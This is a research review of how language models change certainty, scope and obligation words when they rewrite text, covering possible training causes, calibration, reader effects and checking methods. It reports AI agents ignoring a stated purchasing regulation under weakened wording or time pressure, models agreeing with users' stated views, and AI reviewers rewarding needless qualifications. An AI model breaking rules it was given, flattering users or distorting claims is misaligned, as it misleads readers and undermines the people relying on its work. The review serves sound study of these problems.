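Hart and colleagues also considered whether models sound old-fashioned because they learned from old books. This seems unlikely, because "need to" was rare in mid-twentieth-century books, but ChatGPT used it more often than people did in answers to questions (8.7 times per 10,000 words compared with 6.4). ChatGPT's more frequent use of "need to" could come from instructions on the web or from post-training, which teaches a model to answer requests in the style of a helpful guide.

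The rival explanation is that alignment, the training meant to make models helpful and harmless, also makes them less forceful. Hart and colleagues cite Tantucci and Culpeper, who found that ChatGPT stayed more polite than people in escalating disputes and attributed this to alignment. A model trained to be polite may well avoid "you have to apologise". Hart and colleagues reply that eleven separately aligned models all used fewer obligation words than people, which suggests that the cause is in the training text they share. But developers also use similar alignment methods and have similar aims, so the models could have learned the same restraint during alignment.

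Juzek and Ward's results show that a model can become more formal during post-training. The tuned Llama used 814 words significantly more often than its base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its output than in the human-written abstracts. Both versions had learned from the original training text, so that text alone can't explain the difference between them. The words are mostly academic ones rather than terms of obligation, though the list includes "necessitate", which was rare in both versions' output.

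Models also make existing text more formal when they edit it. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models cut pronouns in student essays by 40% to 60%, and by 31% to 56% when asked for only minimal edits. People who revised the same kind of essay usually changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. A model that makes a personal essay impersonal could easily replace "we have to" with "it is necessary to", which changes the tone but keeps the obligation. This study, like Hart's, tested only models that had gone through post-training, so it can't show which stage of training introduced the formality.

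### Could one cause explain all three changes?

RLHF could in principle teach the same model to delete hedges, soften directives or add defensive qualifications depending on the request, because a reward model scores each answer in the context of its request. Raters might prefer a direct answer to a factual question, tactful advice about a family conflict and careful wording in a research paper.

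This explanation would fit almost any result. If models had strengthened rules, one could just as easily say that raters like clear instructions. To test the explanation, researchers need to measure what raters prefer in each situation. They have done so for hedges in answers to questions, but none of the reward-model studies described here compared "must" with "should". The rise in "must" in some genres also makes a general preference for gentle wording less plausible.

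The defensive revisions are harder to fit into a single explanation. GPT-6 Astra added qualifications when asked to check claims or prepare for criticism, but not when asked to polish, so it hadn't simply learned to avoid doubt or to add disclaimers to everything. RLHF alone can't explain why this behaviour became so common only in recent GPT versions, because OpenAI had already used it on the GPT-3 model that Zhou and colleagues tested. Something more specific must have changed, such as the preference data, the reward or another stage of training. Liao and colleagues saw only the models' output and say they can't tell which aspect of training is responsible.

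Training on scores from AI reviewers could produce this behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted as peer reviewers and scored rewritten paragraphs from 1 to 10. On average, they scored rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than polished versions by the same model. When another model removed only the ungrounded qualifications, the overall score fell by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12, although human annotators had found most of the qualifications they checked redundant.

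Part of the fall in scores may reflect lost content, because scores fell further when the model had removed more words. Even so, training a language model with reviewers like these would probably make it add more disclaimers, and the same process could make it remove hedges under a different reward. There's no public evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra this way. Liao and colleagues warn against using AI review scores to train models to revise text without checking the qualifications against the evidence.

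These shifts could therefore come from a single process, but not from a single preference. Even within one model, the direction can depend on the task. GPT-5.4 more often lowered certainty in news and raised it in radiology.

### Testing the same model at every stage

The most useful experiment would give the same rewriting tasks to an open model after each stage of its training. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a natural choice because its developers released the intermediate versions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used 13 of them to find when the model's answers become less varied, and a study of certainty could follow the same plan.

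The tasks should include paraphrasing, news writing, polishing and revising for peer review, with a balanced mix of hedged and plain findings and of stricter and looser rules. The stage at which a shift first appears would then narrow down its source:

| First appearance of the shift | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Base model | The original training text |
| After SFT | The example answers |
| After DPO | The pairs of preferred and rejected answers |
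| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | A side effect of rewarding correct solutions |

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers usually show them a few worked examples first. In a rewriting study, these examples would have to preserve certainty and obligation exactly, or the model might copy a bias from them. Huang and colleagues faced a similar problem and tested their tuned models both in the normal chat format and with the plain prompts they had used for the base models. Without the chat format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models, so the format explained only part of the increase. A rewriting study would need the same check. It should also record how often each version copies the source unchanged, because a base model that copies every sentence would seem perfectly faithful.

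Researchers could also compare the probabilities that each checkpoint assigns to two fixed paraphrases of a source. For "The drug may reduce falls", the paraphrases could be "The drug may lower the number of falls" and "The drug lowers the number of falls". If the odds of the version without "may" rise from 0.25 to 1.85 during DPO, as in the invented example, and β is 0.1, the change is equivalent to that version earning 0.2 more reward than the other. This method needs no LLM judge and would also work for "must" and "should".

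Even a clear jump after DPO would not prove that human preferences caused it, because most of the preferences in Olmo 3's training did not come from humans. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pairs in which the preferred answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a much weaker model. The chat version's data also includes pairs that a GPT model judged. A jump after SFT would be ambiguous too, because many of the example answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Olmo 3 could have picked up the effects of human preferences by imitating these models, which had already learned them.

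Comparing released checkpoints is also only observational. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which followed a different ability through the training stages of the earlier OLMo 2, notes that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of one training objective. Each stage changes the data as well as the method.

Researchers would therefore need to train several copies of the same SFT checkpoint themselves, changing only the preference data. One copy could learn from ordinary human comparisons, and another from the same comparisons balanced so that hedged and plain answers won equally often. A third could learn from the choices of people who had seen the source and picked the more faithful rewrite. If the first copy dropped more hedges than the other two, human preferences would be a cause. Leng and colleagues' corrected reward model shows that this kind of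 experiment is practical, at least for stated confidence.

The researchers could train a fourth copy on the verdicts of AI reviewers to see whether it starts to add disclaimers when preparing a paper for review. To study obligations, they could ask raters to choose between versions of the same advice that use "must", "should" and "have to". This would show whether people prefer softer directives or only more formal ones.

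These results might not apply to commercial models. *Not X, but When* (2026) found an overused Mandarin sentence pattern 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters in commercial models, 0.9 times in human writing, and fewer than 0.5 times in ten of twelve open checkpoints. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that post-training made open models more likely to agree with a view stated by the user, and in one of them the increase was sharpest at the DPO stage. Recent commercial models were less affected by a leading "right?" at the end of a question, possibly because of a training step that the open models lack. Even if Olmo 3 kept its hedges at every stage, preference data that only the developers of Claude and Gemini can examine could still have caused the inflation in those models.

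## How do the shifts affect calibration, readers and AI agents?

When a rewrite deletes a hedge, readers have less reason to doubt the claim, even though it is no more likely to be true. The harm depends on how much attention readers pay to hedges. Obligations work differently because a rule is something people follow or break, rather than a claim that can be true or false.

### A worked example of lost calibration

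The numbers in this example are invented. A report contains 100 claims with "may", of which 60 are true, and 100 plain claims with "is", of which 90 are true. Its readers have learned these rates, so they give each "may" claim a 60% chance of being true and each "is" claim a 90% chance. The report is perfectly calibrated for these readers.

The Brier score measures how good such probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between the probability p that a reader gives a claim and the outcome o, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

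> Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A true "may" claim contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and a false one contributes (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so the "may" claims average 0.24. The "is" claims average 0.09, and the whole report scores 0.165.

A model then rewrites the report and turns 40 of the "may" claims, chosen at random, into "is" claims. About 24 of the 40 are true.

| | Claims | True | Readers' trust |
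|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "may" | 100 | 60 (60%) | 60% |
| Original, "is" | 100 | 90 (90%) | 90% |
| Rewrite, "may" | 60 | 36 (60%) | 60% |
| Rewrite, "is" | 140 | 114 (81%) | 90% |

The Brier score worsens from 0.165 to 0.183. The whole increase comes from the 40 altered claims, whose average rises from 0.24 to 0.33.

Readers might eventually notice that plain claims in rewritten reports are true only 81% of the time, and lower their trust to match. They would be calibrated again, but the score would improve only to 0.178, because the "is" group now mixes well-supported claims with doubtful ones. Deleting the hedges removes the information readers need to tell these claims apart, and they can't recover it by becoming more sceptical.

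Adding hedges at random worsens the score by the same amount. If the model had turned 40 of the "is" claims into "may" claims, the score would also have risen to 0.183. The practical consequences could still be very different, since a doctor who trusts a doubtful diagnosis makes a different mistake from one who doubts a sound diagnosis.

The result also depends on which claims the model changes. If it strengthened 40 "may" claims that were all true, the score would improve to 0.135, so a model that could tell which tentative findings were correct would help its readers by strengthening those. Little evidence suggests that models choose claims this way. Belem and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's support for a claim and the change in certainty when it rewrote the claim.

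### Calibration of a model's own answers

Research on the calibration of language models usually concerns how well a model's confidence in its own answers matches their accuracy, rather than how the model changes the certainty of text it rewrites. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

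Good calibration of this kind doesn't guarantee faithful rewriting. A model whose confidence exactly matches how often its own answers are right could still change a radiologist's "may" to "is", because that "may" reflects what the radiologist could see. A badly calibrated model could also copy every hedge correctly.

A model's wording can also fail to convey how reliable its answers are. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 Americans answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to words.

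They then paired correct answers with wrong ones and measured how often the correct one had received more confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence reached 75% to 78%, but people who read the models' usual explanations reached only 59% to 60%. The internal confidence contained useful information about which answers to doubt, and the explanations left most of it out. A rewrite that drops hedges causes a similar loss, except that the lost information was already written in the original text.

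### How hedges change what readers believe

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with one of three levels of certainty: "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' trust rose clearly at each step, for all three models. Trust also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

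The researchers then kept only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' trust was better calibrated, and they could more reliably tell which answers were correct. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

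Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Rewrites rarely change certainty this much. They more often turn a hedged statement into a plain one, so an experiment with plain statements is more informative about their effect.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, ran an experiment with 304 American adults. Participants read factual claims and opinions and rated their belief or agreement on a slider from 0 to 100. They then read an AI response and rated the same claim or opinion again. The researchers prepared three versions of each response with the same content: one with hedges, one with certainty markers such as "undoubtedly", and one with neither.

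| Wording of the response | Average shift towards the AI's position (points) | Trials in which people moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% |
| Plain | 15.6 | 17.6% |
| With certainty markers | 13.2 | 17.5% |

Plain responses moved people about 50% further than hedged ones did, and adding certainty markers to make the wording emphatic didn't move them any further. Only plain responses made people significantly more likely to change sides than hedged ones did. The researchers compared plain and emphatic responses with hedged ones but didn't report a direct test between plain and emphatic, so the evidence that plain wording persuades people more than emphatic wording is weaker.

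If the same holds for rewrites, losing a hedge matters more than gaining a certainty marker. The hedges lost from Du and colleagues' medical documents would then be a greater concern than emphasis added to claims that were already confident.

Wu and colleagues' participants also shifted their beliefs further when those beliefs were weak to begin with. Patients reading a simplified X-ray report often have no prior opinion about the finding, so they may be especially easy to sway.

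In the experiment's factual tasks, the AI was always right, so people who trusted it more got more answers right. The experiment therefore does not show that dropping hedges leads people into error. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study that does provide such evidence, in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on incorrect AI answers.

All of these experiments used a model's answers to questions or its comments on opinions, and none compared readers of an original text with readers of a model's rewrite. Readers of a summary may respond more strongly to its wording, because they will probably attribute the confidence to the scientists or doctors who wrote the original. They may respond less strongly if they know the topic or have the source to hand.

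A false impression could also outlast the text that caused it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as relying on an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief. In the final stage it describes, the person holds the belief independently and has integrated it with other beliefs. A reader who reaches that stage with a claim from an overconfident summary may no longer connect the claim to the summary, and correcting the summary would then do little to change the belief.

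### How readers understand generics

A rewrite that broadens a finding misleads readers only if they take the broader wording seriously. To test whether they do, Peters and colleagues recruited 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and ran ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 50 times each. The people and models rated 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Each person saw six conclusions as generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six in the past tense and six with a hedge.

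Across all groups, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.36 points on a five-point scale compared with the generic, and a hedge lowered them by 0.30. These differences are modest, but the evidence behind the finding was the same each time, so changing "reduced" to "reduces" can by itself make a finding seem to apply more widely.

The effects on credibility were smaller. Participants found hedged findings slightly less credible than generics (by 0.14 points) and past-tense findings slightly more credible (by 0.05), so a writer can keep the past tense without making a finding harder to believe. In their comments, participants criticised "might" in particular. One said that a claim with "might" is so guarded that it "avoids stating anything at all".

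The groups also read the same generics differently. This table shows how their ratings differed from those of laypeople:

| Group | How widely the finding applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Researchers who read "statins reduce cardiovascular events" mostly infer the usual limits on the claim, but laypeople infer fewer of them. A researcher who writes that sentence may assume that all readers will infer them. Psychologists also responded more to tense. When a finding appeared in the past tense, their ratings of how widely it applied fell by 0.49 points more than laypeople's did. Rewriting a finding in the present tense therefore removes a signal that psychologists use more than the public does.

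ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated generics as broader in scope and more credible than laypeople did, and they differed even more from laypeople on the scope of past-tense findings. A model that works from another model's summary is therefore unlikely to correct for limits the summary left out. The ratings show how the models respond to such wording, and don't imply that they hold beliefs about statins.

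### The cost of too many qualifications

Extra caution can make a text harder to read, but the AI reviewers in the study by Liao and colleagues gave it higher scores. Paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns drew 0.21 more complaints per review about excessive hedging than polished versions did, but 0.42 fewer about overclaiming. Even when the reviewers called a paragraph too cautious, they scored it above the polished version. When another model cut only the ungrounded qualifications, the reviewers complained that the claims were broad or that the paragraph did not discuss its limitations.

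Liao and colleagues also asked four senior doctoral students in computer science to read GPT-6 Astra's versions of 20 paragraphs that analysed or discussed results. Each student saw one version of each paragraph and didn't know where it came from.

| Rating | Polished | Revised for a reviewer's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Flow (1–7) | 6.05 | 5.25 |
| Effort needed (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
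| Ease of identifying the main claim (1–7) | 6.10 | 5.78 |
| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The four students found the revised paragraphs harder to read, although the AI reviewers had rated such paragraphs clearer. The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, but the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and four readers are too few to generalize from. The students also compared whole rewrites, so their ratings, unlike the AI reviewers' scores for the trimmed versions, don't isolate the effect of the qualifications.

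Some of GPT-6 Astra's changes corrected overstated claims, which improved calibration, so the large drop in the authors' apparent certainty is not necessarily a fault. The redundant qualifications are more clearly a fault. An author who chose between drafts by AI review score would tend to pick the version these students found more tiring.

### AI that reads only abstracts

AI systems also read research for people, and paywalls often limit them to the abstract. Thelwall found that the discussion section was more cautious than the abstract in most of the journals compared, and warns that systems that read only abstracts could become overconfident.

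The ratings by gpt-oss-120b differed little between sections of articles in humanities and social science journals. In the other journals, the section rated boldest was sometimes the abstract and sometimes the conclusion. Thelwall chose not to compare the ratings with human ones, because the question was how a language model would interpret the text.

The model had the full article each time and rated all three sections in one response. Thelwall did not test a model that had only the abstract. Such a model would plausibly repeat the abstract's confidence, since it would not have the caveats left out of the abstract, but it could also add hedges that the abstract lacks.

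Limited access to sources is probably only part of the problem, because the research agents that Singha Roy and colleagues tested still overstated many conclusions even with the full documents. A direct test would have the same model report an article's main finding from the abstract and then from the full text, and compare the certainty of the two reports.

If models do inherit the confidence of abstracts, the decline in hedging since 2022 would make the problem worse. A model would start from a firmer abstract than it would have a few years ago, and might then make the claim even firmer in its summary.

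### Weakened rules and lost compliance

A Brier score can't measure the harm of weakening "Clinics must test kidney function", because a rule isn't true or false. The harm is that fewer clinics run the test. Suppose 950 of 1,000 clinics comply with "must" and 800 comply with "should". If a summary replaces "must" with "should", 150 fewer clinics would run the test. Strengthening a rule can also do harm, for example if clinics order needless tests or refuse a reasonable exception.

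*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) measured compliance in twelve models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant. An employee asked the assistant which of five suppliers to use for printer toner. The assistant's instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The two suppliers with the required certificate charged at least $5,200, while the cheapest supplier without one charged $2,800. An agent counted as compliant if it recommended a certified supplier.

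In one set of tests, the researchers changed only the verb that expressed the obligation, using seven expressions from "requires" and "must use" down to "recommends" and "encourages". They ran up to 25 trials for each combination of verb and fine. The table gives compliance rates in per cent for two of the models.

| Model and verb | No fine mentioned | Small fine, audit unlikely | Medium fine, audit possible | Large fine, audit likely |
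|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, "expects" | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, "recommends" | 8 | 24 | 88 | 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, "encourages" | 0 | 4 | 64 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, "expects" | 96 | 75 | 96 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, "recommends" | 78 | 64 | 88 | 88 |

Grok's compliance fell sharply when "expects" was replaced with "recommends" and the expected cost of a fine was low. DeepSeek's fell much less, and some of its differences could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for single cells are about 20 points wide. The verb made little difference to other models' compliance. GPT-OSS-120B complied in every trial with all seven expressions, and Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance fell in only one condition, to 64% for "encourages" with no fine.

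Grok arguably treated "recommends" correctly, since ignoring a recommendation doesn't break a rule. The danger arises when a summary in the agent's instructions changes a law's "requires" to "recommends", because an agent like Grok would then stop complying almost entirely, even though it had read its instructions correctly. Replacing "must" with "should" might do less damage, since Okamoto and colleagues group "should use" with "expects", and Grok nearly always complied with "expects".

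Agents may also comply less when a text mentions a rule without stating what it requires. Another comparison used instructions stating either that the regulation "now requires" certified suppliers or only that the state had "enacted an environmental regulation" covering purchases from uncertified ones. When no fine was mentioned, average compliance across the twelve models fell from 98% with the first wording to 70% with the second. Gemma 4 fell from 100% to 32% and Gemini 3 Flash from 100% to 40%. The second wording omits what the regulation requires, as summaries easily can, so the agents lost part of the rule's content as well as its force.

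Even the name of the penalty can affect compliance. When the medium fine applied, Gemini 3 Flash complied in 64% of trials if the text called the penalty a "fine" but in only 28% if it called it a "charge". Okamoto and colleagues suggest that market vocabulary makes the penalty seem like a price. A paraphrase could swap these two words but keep "must", and a check on obligation words would miss the change.

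The researchers wrote all the wordings themselves, so the tests show how much a weakened rule could reduce compliance, not how often models weaken rules. The agents also faced only one kind of purchase, and other pressures could matter more than the verb. For example, when an employee said the order was urgent, a small fine applied, and the text only reported the regulation, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less.

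### When a modal verb creates a duty

Models can also treat ordinary advice as an obligation. *Deontological Keyword Bias* tested this by adding "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to descriptions of everyday situations that involved no duty. The models then classified each sentence as deontic (expressing an obligation) or not. They labelled at most 4% of the sentences deontic without the added words, but with them GPT-4o labelled 98% deontic and GPT-4o-mini 96%. The paper's summary reports over 90% for language models in general, but the other four models in its detailed results ranged from 54% to 89%.

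Part of this bias could come from the definition of "deontic", because a linguist might apply the term to any advice with "should". But the bias persisted when the researchers asked whether the sentence was an obligation, or whether it mandated compliance in all cases.

People were also influenced by these words, but less so. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), the following were the average ratings:

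| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations, no obligation word | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday situations, with an obligation word | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| Real duties, no obligation word | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| Real duties, with an obligation word | 4.17 | 4.95 |

GPT-4o therefore made errors in both directions. It classified almost any sentence with an obligation word as stating a duty, and hardly any sentence without such a word. A model like this could treat a friendly suggestion as binding if a rewrite adds "should" to it. It could also miss a real duty that a rewrite states without an obligation word, even though a human reader would probably still recognise it.

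The choice of obligation word made less difference. On average across the everyday sentences, the models answered yes in 86% of cases with "must" and 79% with "should". Grok's compliance also stayed high for "expects" and fell sharply only for "recommends". Some models may therefore treat rules as either binding or optional, and largely ignore the middle level, where an agent may depart from a rule for a good reason. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and GPT-4o is now old, so this is a possibility to test in current agents.

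## Which instructions and checks keep certainty and obligation intact?

Telling a model to preserve a text's certainty helps, but in the published tests a large share of rewrites still changed the certainty. A general request for accuracy can make a summary overgeneralise more. Nobody appears to have tested instructions for preserving obligations, so checking the rewrite against its source is the most dependable way to keep "must" and "should" intact.

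### Instructions to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues repeated their two scientific tasks with three sentences added to the prompt, one after another: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". The table gives averages for the five models. The ratio is the number of upward shifts per downward shift.

| Prompt | Paraphrases distorted (%) | Ratio | News rewrites distorted (%) | Ratio |
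|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.6 | 1.4 | 64.3 | 1.6 |
| With the first two sentences | 42.8 | 1.4 | 47.3 | 1.9 |
| With all three | 40.1 | 1.0 | 41.9 | about 1 or lower |

The first two sentences produced most of the reduction but left the bias towards certainty in place. The third removed the bias but lowered the totals only a little further. It cut the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original from 24.6% to 19.4%, but the share that sounded less certain rose from about 18% to 21%, so part of the balance came from new errors in the other direction.

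Strengthening some claims and weakening equally many does as much damage as changing the same total in one direction. In the earlier example of a report with 100 "may" claims (60 true) and 100 "is" claims (90 true), strengthening 40 of the "may" claims at random worsened the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.183. If a model instead strengthens 20 "may" claims and weakens 20 "is" claims, the score is again 0.183. The report still has 100 claims of each kind, so counting hedges would not reveal the changes. But 66% of the "may" claims are now true, and 84% of the "is" claims, so readers can learn less from the wording about which claims to trust.

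Du and colleagues tested a longer "guarded" prompt on their medical documents. It told models to use only information in the source, to keep its meaning and level of detail, and not to "convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements". The share of conditions in the summaries for clinicians that kept their original level of certainty rose from 43–46% to 56–63%. In the versions for patients, it rose only from 34–39% to 43–48%, and 34–40% of the conditions still became definite assertions. The ordinary prompt for patients had already told models not to change the meaning, so models evidently don't treat hedges as part of the meaning unless the prompt mentions hedges.

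The guarded prompt forbids only one kind of change. It didn't make models add noticeably more doubt, but the benchmark contains no firm positive statements that a model could have hedged. Since Belem's team found more weakened claims after asking models to preserve certainty, a prompt should probably forbid both strengthening and weakening claims.

### Why asking for accuracy can backfire

Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two longer prompts. One told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and the other told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. These are the numbers of summaries with a generalised conclusion, out of 100 medical abstracts:

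| Model | Plain | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Overall, the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), but the effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek produced 41 more summaries with generalised conclusions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced seven fewer. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall.

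Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with "ironic rebound" in psychology, where people who try not to think of a pink elephant think of it more. Mentioning inaccuracies in a prompt might likewise increase them. They did not test this, and the other prompt experiments provide little support for it. "Do not hallucinate" and the guarded medical prompt also name the error to avoid, and distortion fell with both. However, those experiments measured certainty rather than scope, and mostly used other models.

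A simpler possible explanation is that the accuracy prompt led models to write fuller summaries. The study counted a summary as generalised if any one of its conclusions was, so a fuller summary would have had more chances to be counted. Comparing summaries of equal length would test this.

"Accurate" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which property of the source to keep. Recent GPT models weakened researchers' claims when given a similar request. Asking for fewer changes isn't reliable either. When Abdulhai and colleagues told models to make only minimal edits to student essays, the models still changed the meaning more than people did when revising, according to a numerical measure of similarity that doesn't separate changes in certainty from other changes.

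Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, but they haven't tested this. The instruction would counter the shift from past to present tense, but a sentence in the past tense can still leave out the dose or the people studied.

### Does a lower temperature help?

Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. If a possible next word has probability p, a temperature of T changes it to:

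> new probability ∝ p^(1/T)

The model then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the more likely words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

The two studies that tested temperature seem to disagree. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0, but in Belem's experiments greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0, made distortion worse for all five models.

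| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarising abstracts | Paraphrasing single findings or rewriting them as news |
| Models | Models from early 2025 or before | Five models tested in 2026 |
| Temperatures compared | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| What counted as a fault | A generic, present-tense or advisory conclusion | Any change in certainty |
| Result at 0 | 76% lower odds of a fault | 9% to 20% more distortion |

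Both results can be right, because lowering the temperature makes a model's more likely wording even more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers and treating each phrase as a single choice, that at a temperature of 1 a model writes "reduces falls" 60% of the time and "may reduce falls" 40% of the time. It would keep the hedge about 36% of the time at 0.7 and never at 0. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would keep the hedge 60% of the time at 1, about 64% at 0.7 and always at 0.

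A model's most likely summary of an abstract may stay close to the source and keep its past tense. The scientific paraphrase prompt included an instruction not to copy phrases, so the most likely wording there may have been a plain, confident verb. This is a guess, because neither study measured both scope and certainty in the same rewrites. Measuring both at several temperatures would test it.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't stop models from dropping hedges. Du and colleagues ran all their models at 0, and with ordinary prompts the models still turned many hedged diagnoses into definite ones.

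### Checking a rewrite claim by claim

A separate check can catch changes that a prompt fails to prevent, partly because models recognise hedges better than they preserve them. When Du's group asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort 500 statements into five levels of certainty, it got 78% right. With ordinary prompts, the same model kept the original level of certainty for only 39% to 46% of the conditions it mentioned. These results come from different samples, but the gap suggests the model often drops hedges it could have identified.

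The following procedure works for a person or a program:

1. Split the source into separate claims and instructions before reading the rewrite.
2. For each one, write down its hedge or certainty marker, its scope (people, conditions, time and tense) and its obligation word, with any exceptions.
3. Find the matching words in the rewrite, and mark anything that has disappeared.
4. Compare the entries and flag every change, upward or downward.
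5. Read the rewrite again for doubts or advice with no counterpart in the source.

Here is a new rewrite of the invented passage about the blood-pressure drug: "In older adults, the drug appeared to lower blood pressure and reduces falls. Clinics should test kidney function before prescribing it and must repeat the test after three months."

| Source | Rewrite | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| lowered blood pressure; no hedge; 240 adults over 65 with high blood pressure, 12 weeks | appeared to lower blood pressure; older adults | Less certain, wider scope |
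| may have reduced falls; same people and period | reduces falls; older adults | More certain, wider scope |
| must test kidney function before prescribing | should test | Weaker obligation |
| should repeat the test after three months | must repeat | Stronger obligation |

All four entries have changed, yet both versions contain one hedge, one "must" and one "should". Word counts would report a perfect match.

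A flagged change is worth a second look, but it may not be an error. For example, replacing "shall" with "must" in a law keeps the duty, and an editor who knows the evidence may decide that a claim needed weakening. After checking, the editor can restore the source's wording or accept the change.

### Where an automatic check would fail

Splitting and matching claims is already difficult. Belem and colleagues couldn't find a clear definition of a claim for whole X-ray reports, so their judge compared sentences instead. If a rewritten sentence is firmer about one finding and weaker about another, a single verdict on the sentence can't record both changes.

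The comparison of certainty is least reliable for small differences. The judge sometimes rated one of "may serve" and "could function as" as more certain than the other, and it tended to examine the second text more thoroughly. Asking twice with the order reversed reveals many of these cases but doesn't resolve them. Gemini 2.5 Flash also confused "probable" with "possible" far more often than it misread a clear denial. Its scores for those two levels rose by about ten points when it was given several statements together, which is another reason to show a checker the source and the rewrite side by side.

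General similarity scores are no substitute for checking certainty directly. Du and colleagues calculated BERTScore, a common measure of how close two texts are in meaning. It stayed between 82% and 86% for every combination of model, task and prompt, while the share of conditions with the right level of certainty ranged from 34% to 63%.

A checker that relies on a language model may see an obligation where there is none because a sentence contains a word like "must". *Deontological Keyword Bias* found this error with "must" and "should", and the effect was slightly stronger for negated forms in everyday sentences. A checker could therefore mistake "that must not be the right key" for a ban.

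It helps to check separately whether each rule is an obligation or a permission. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), models translate legal provisions into logical rules, marking obligations with [O] and permissions with [P]. Evaluators answer a separate question about whether these symbols and any negations are in the right place. In one example, the law permitted a company to close a complaint if the consumer consented, but an early version of the prompt produced a rule obliging the company to close it. Later versions didn't repeat the error.

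A checker could translate both the source and the rewrite this way and compare the symbols. Nobody appears to have tried this on rewrites. The method might miss or misclassify a change from "must" to "should", because "should" fits neither symbol neatly.

### Training and reranking

Belem and colleagues propose generating several rewrites, rejecting any that change the source's certainty, and keeping the best one, a method called reranking. They also propose showing the model worked examples, training it on faithful rewrites, or penalising changes in certainty during preference training and reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues suggest similar training and a check after generation. Neither group tested these proposals, and no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply such a penalty to rewriting.

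Reranking can help if at least one candidate keeps the original certainty. If 40% of rewrites change the certainty and the errors are independent, all four candidates in a set will be wrong in 2.6% of cases (0.4⁴). The real figure would be higher, because a model probably makes similar changes each time it rewrites the same sentence. The judge also has to recognise the faithful candidate. Choosing the one it scores highest will favour changes it can't detect, so researchers would need a different judge, or people, to measure the result.

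The penalty must also apply to each claim. If δᵢ is the change in certainty of claim i, the score to minimise is:

> |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|

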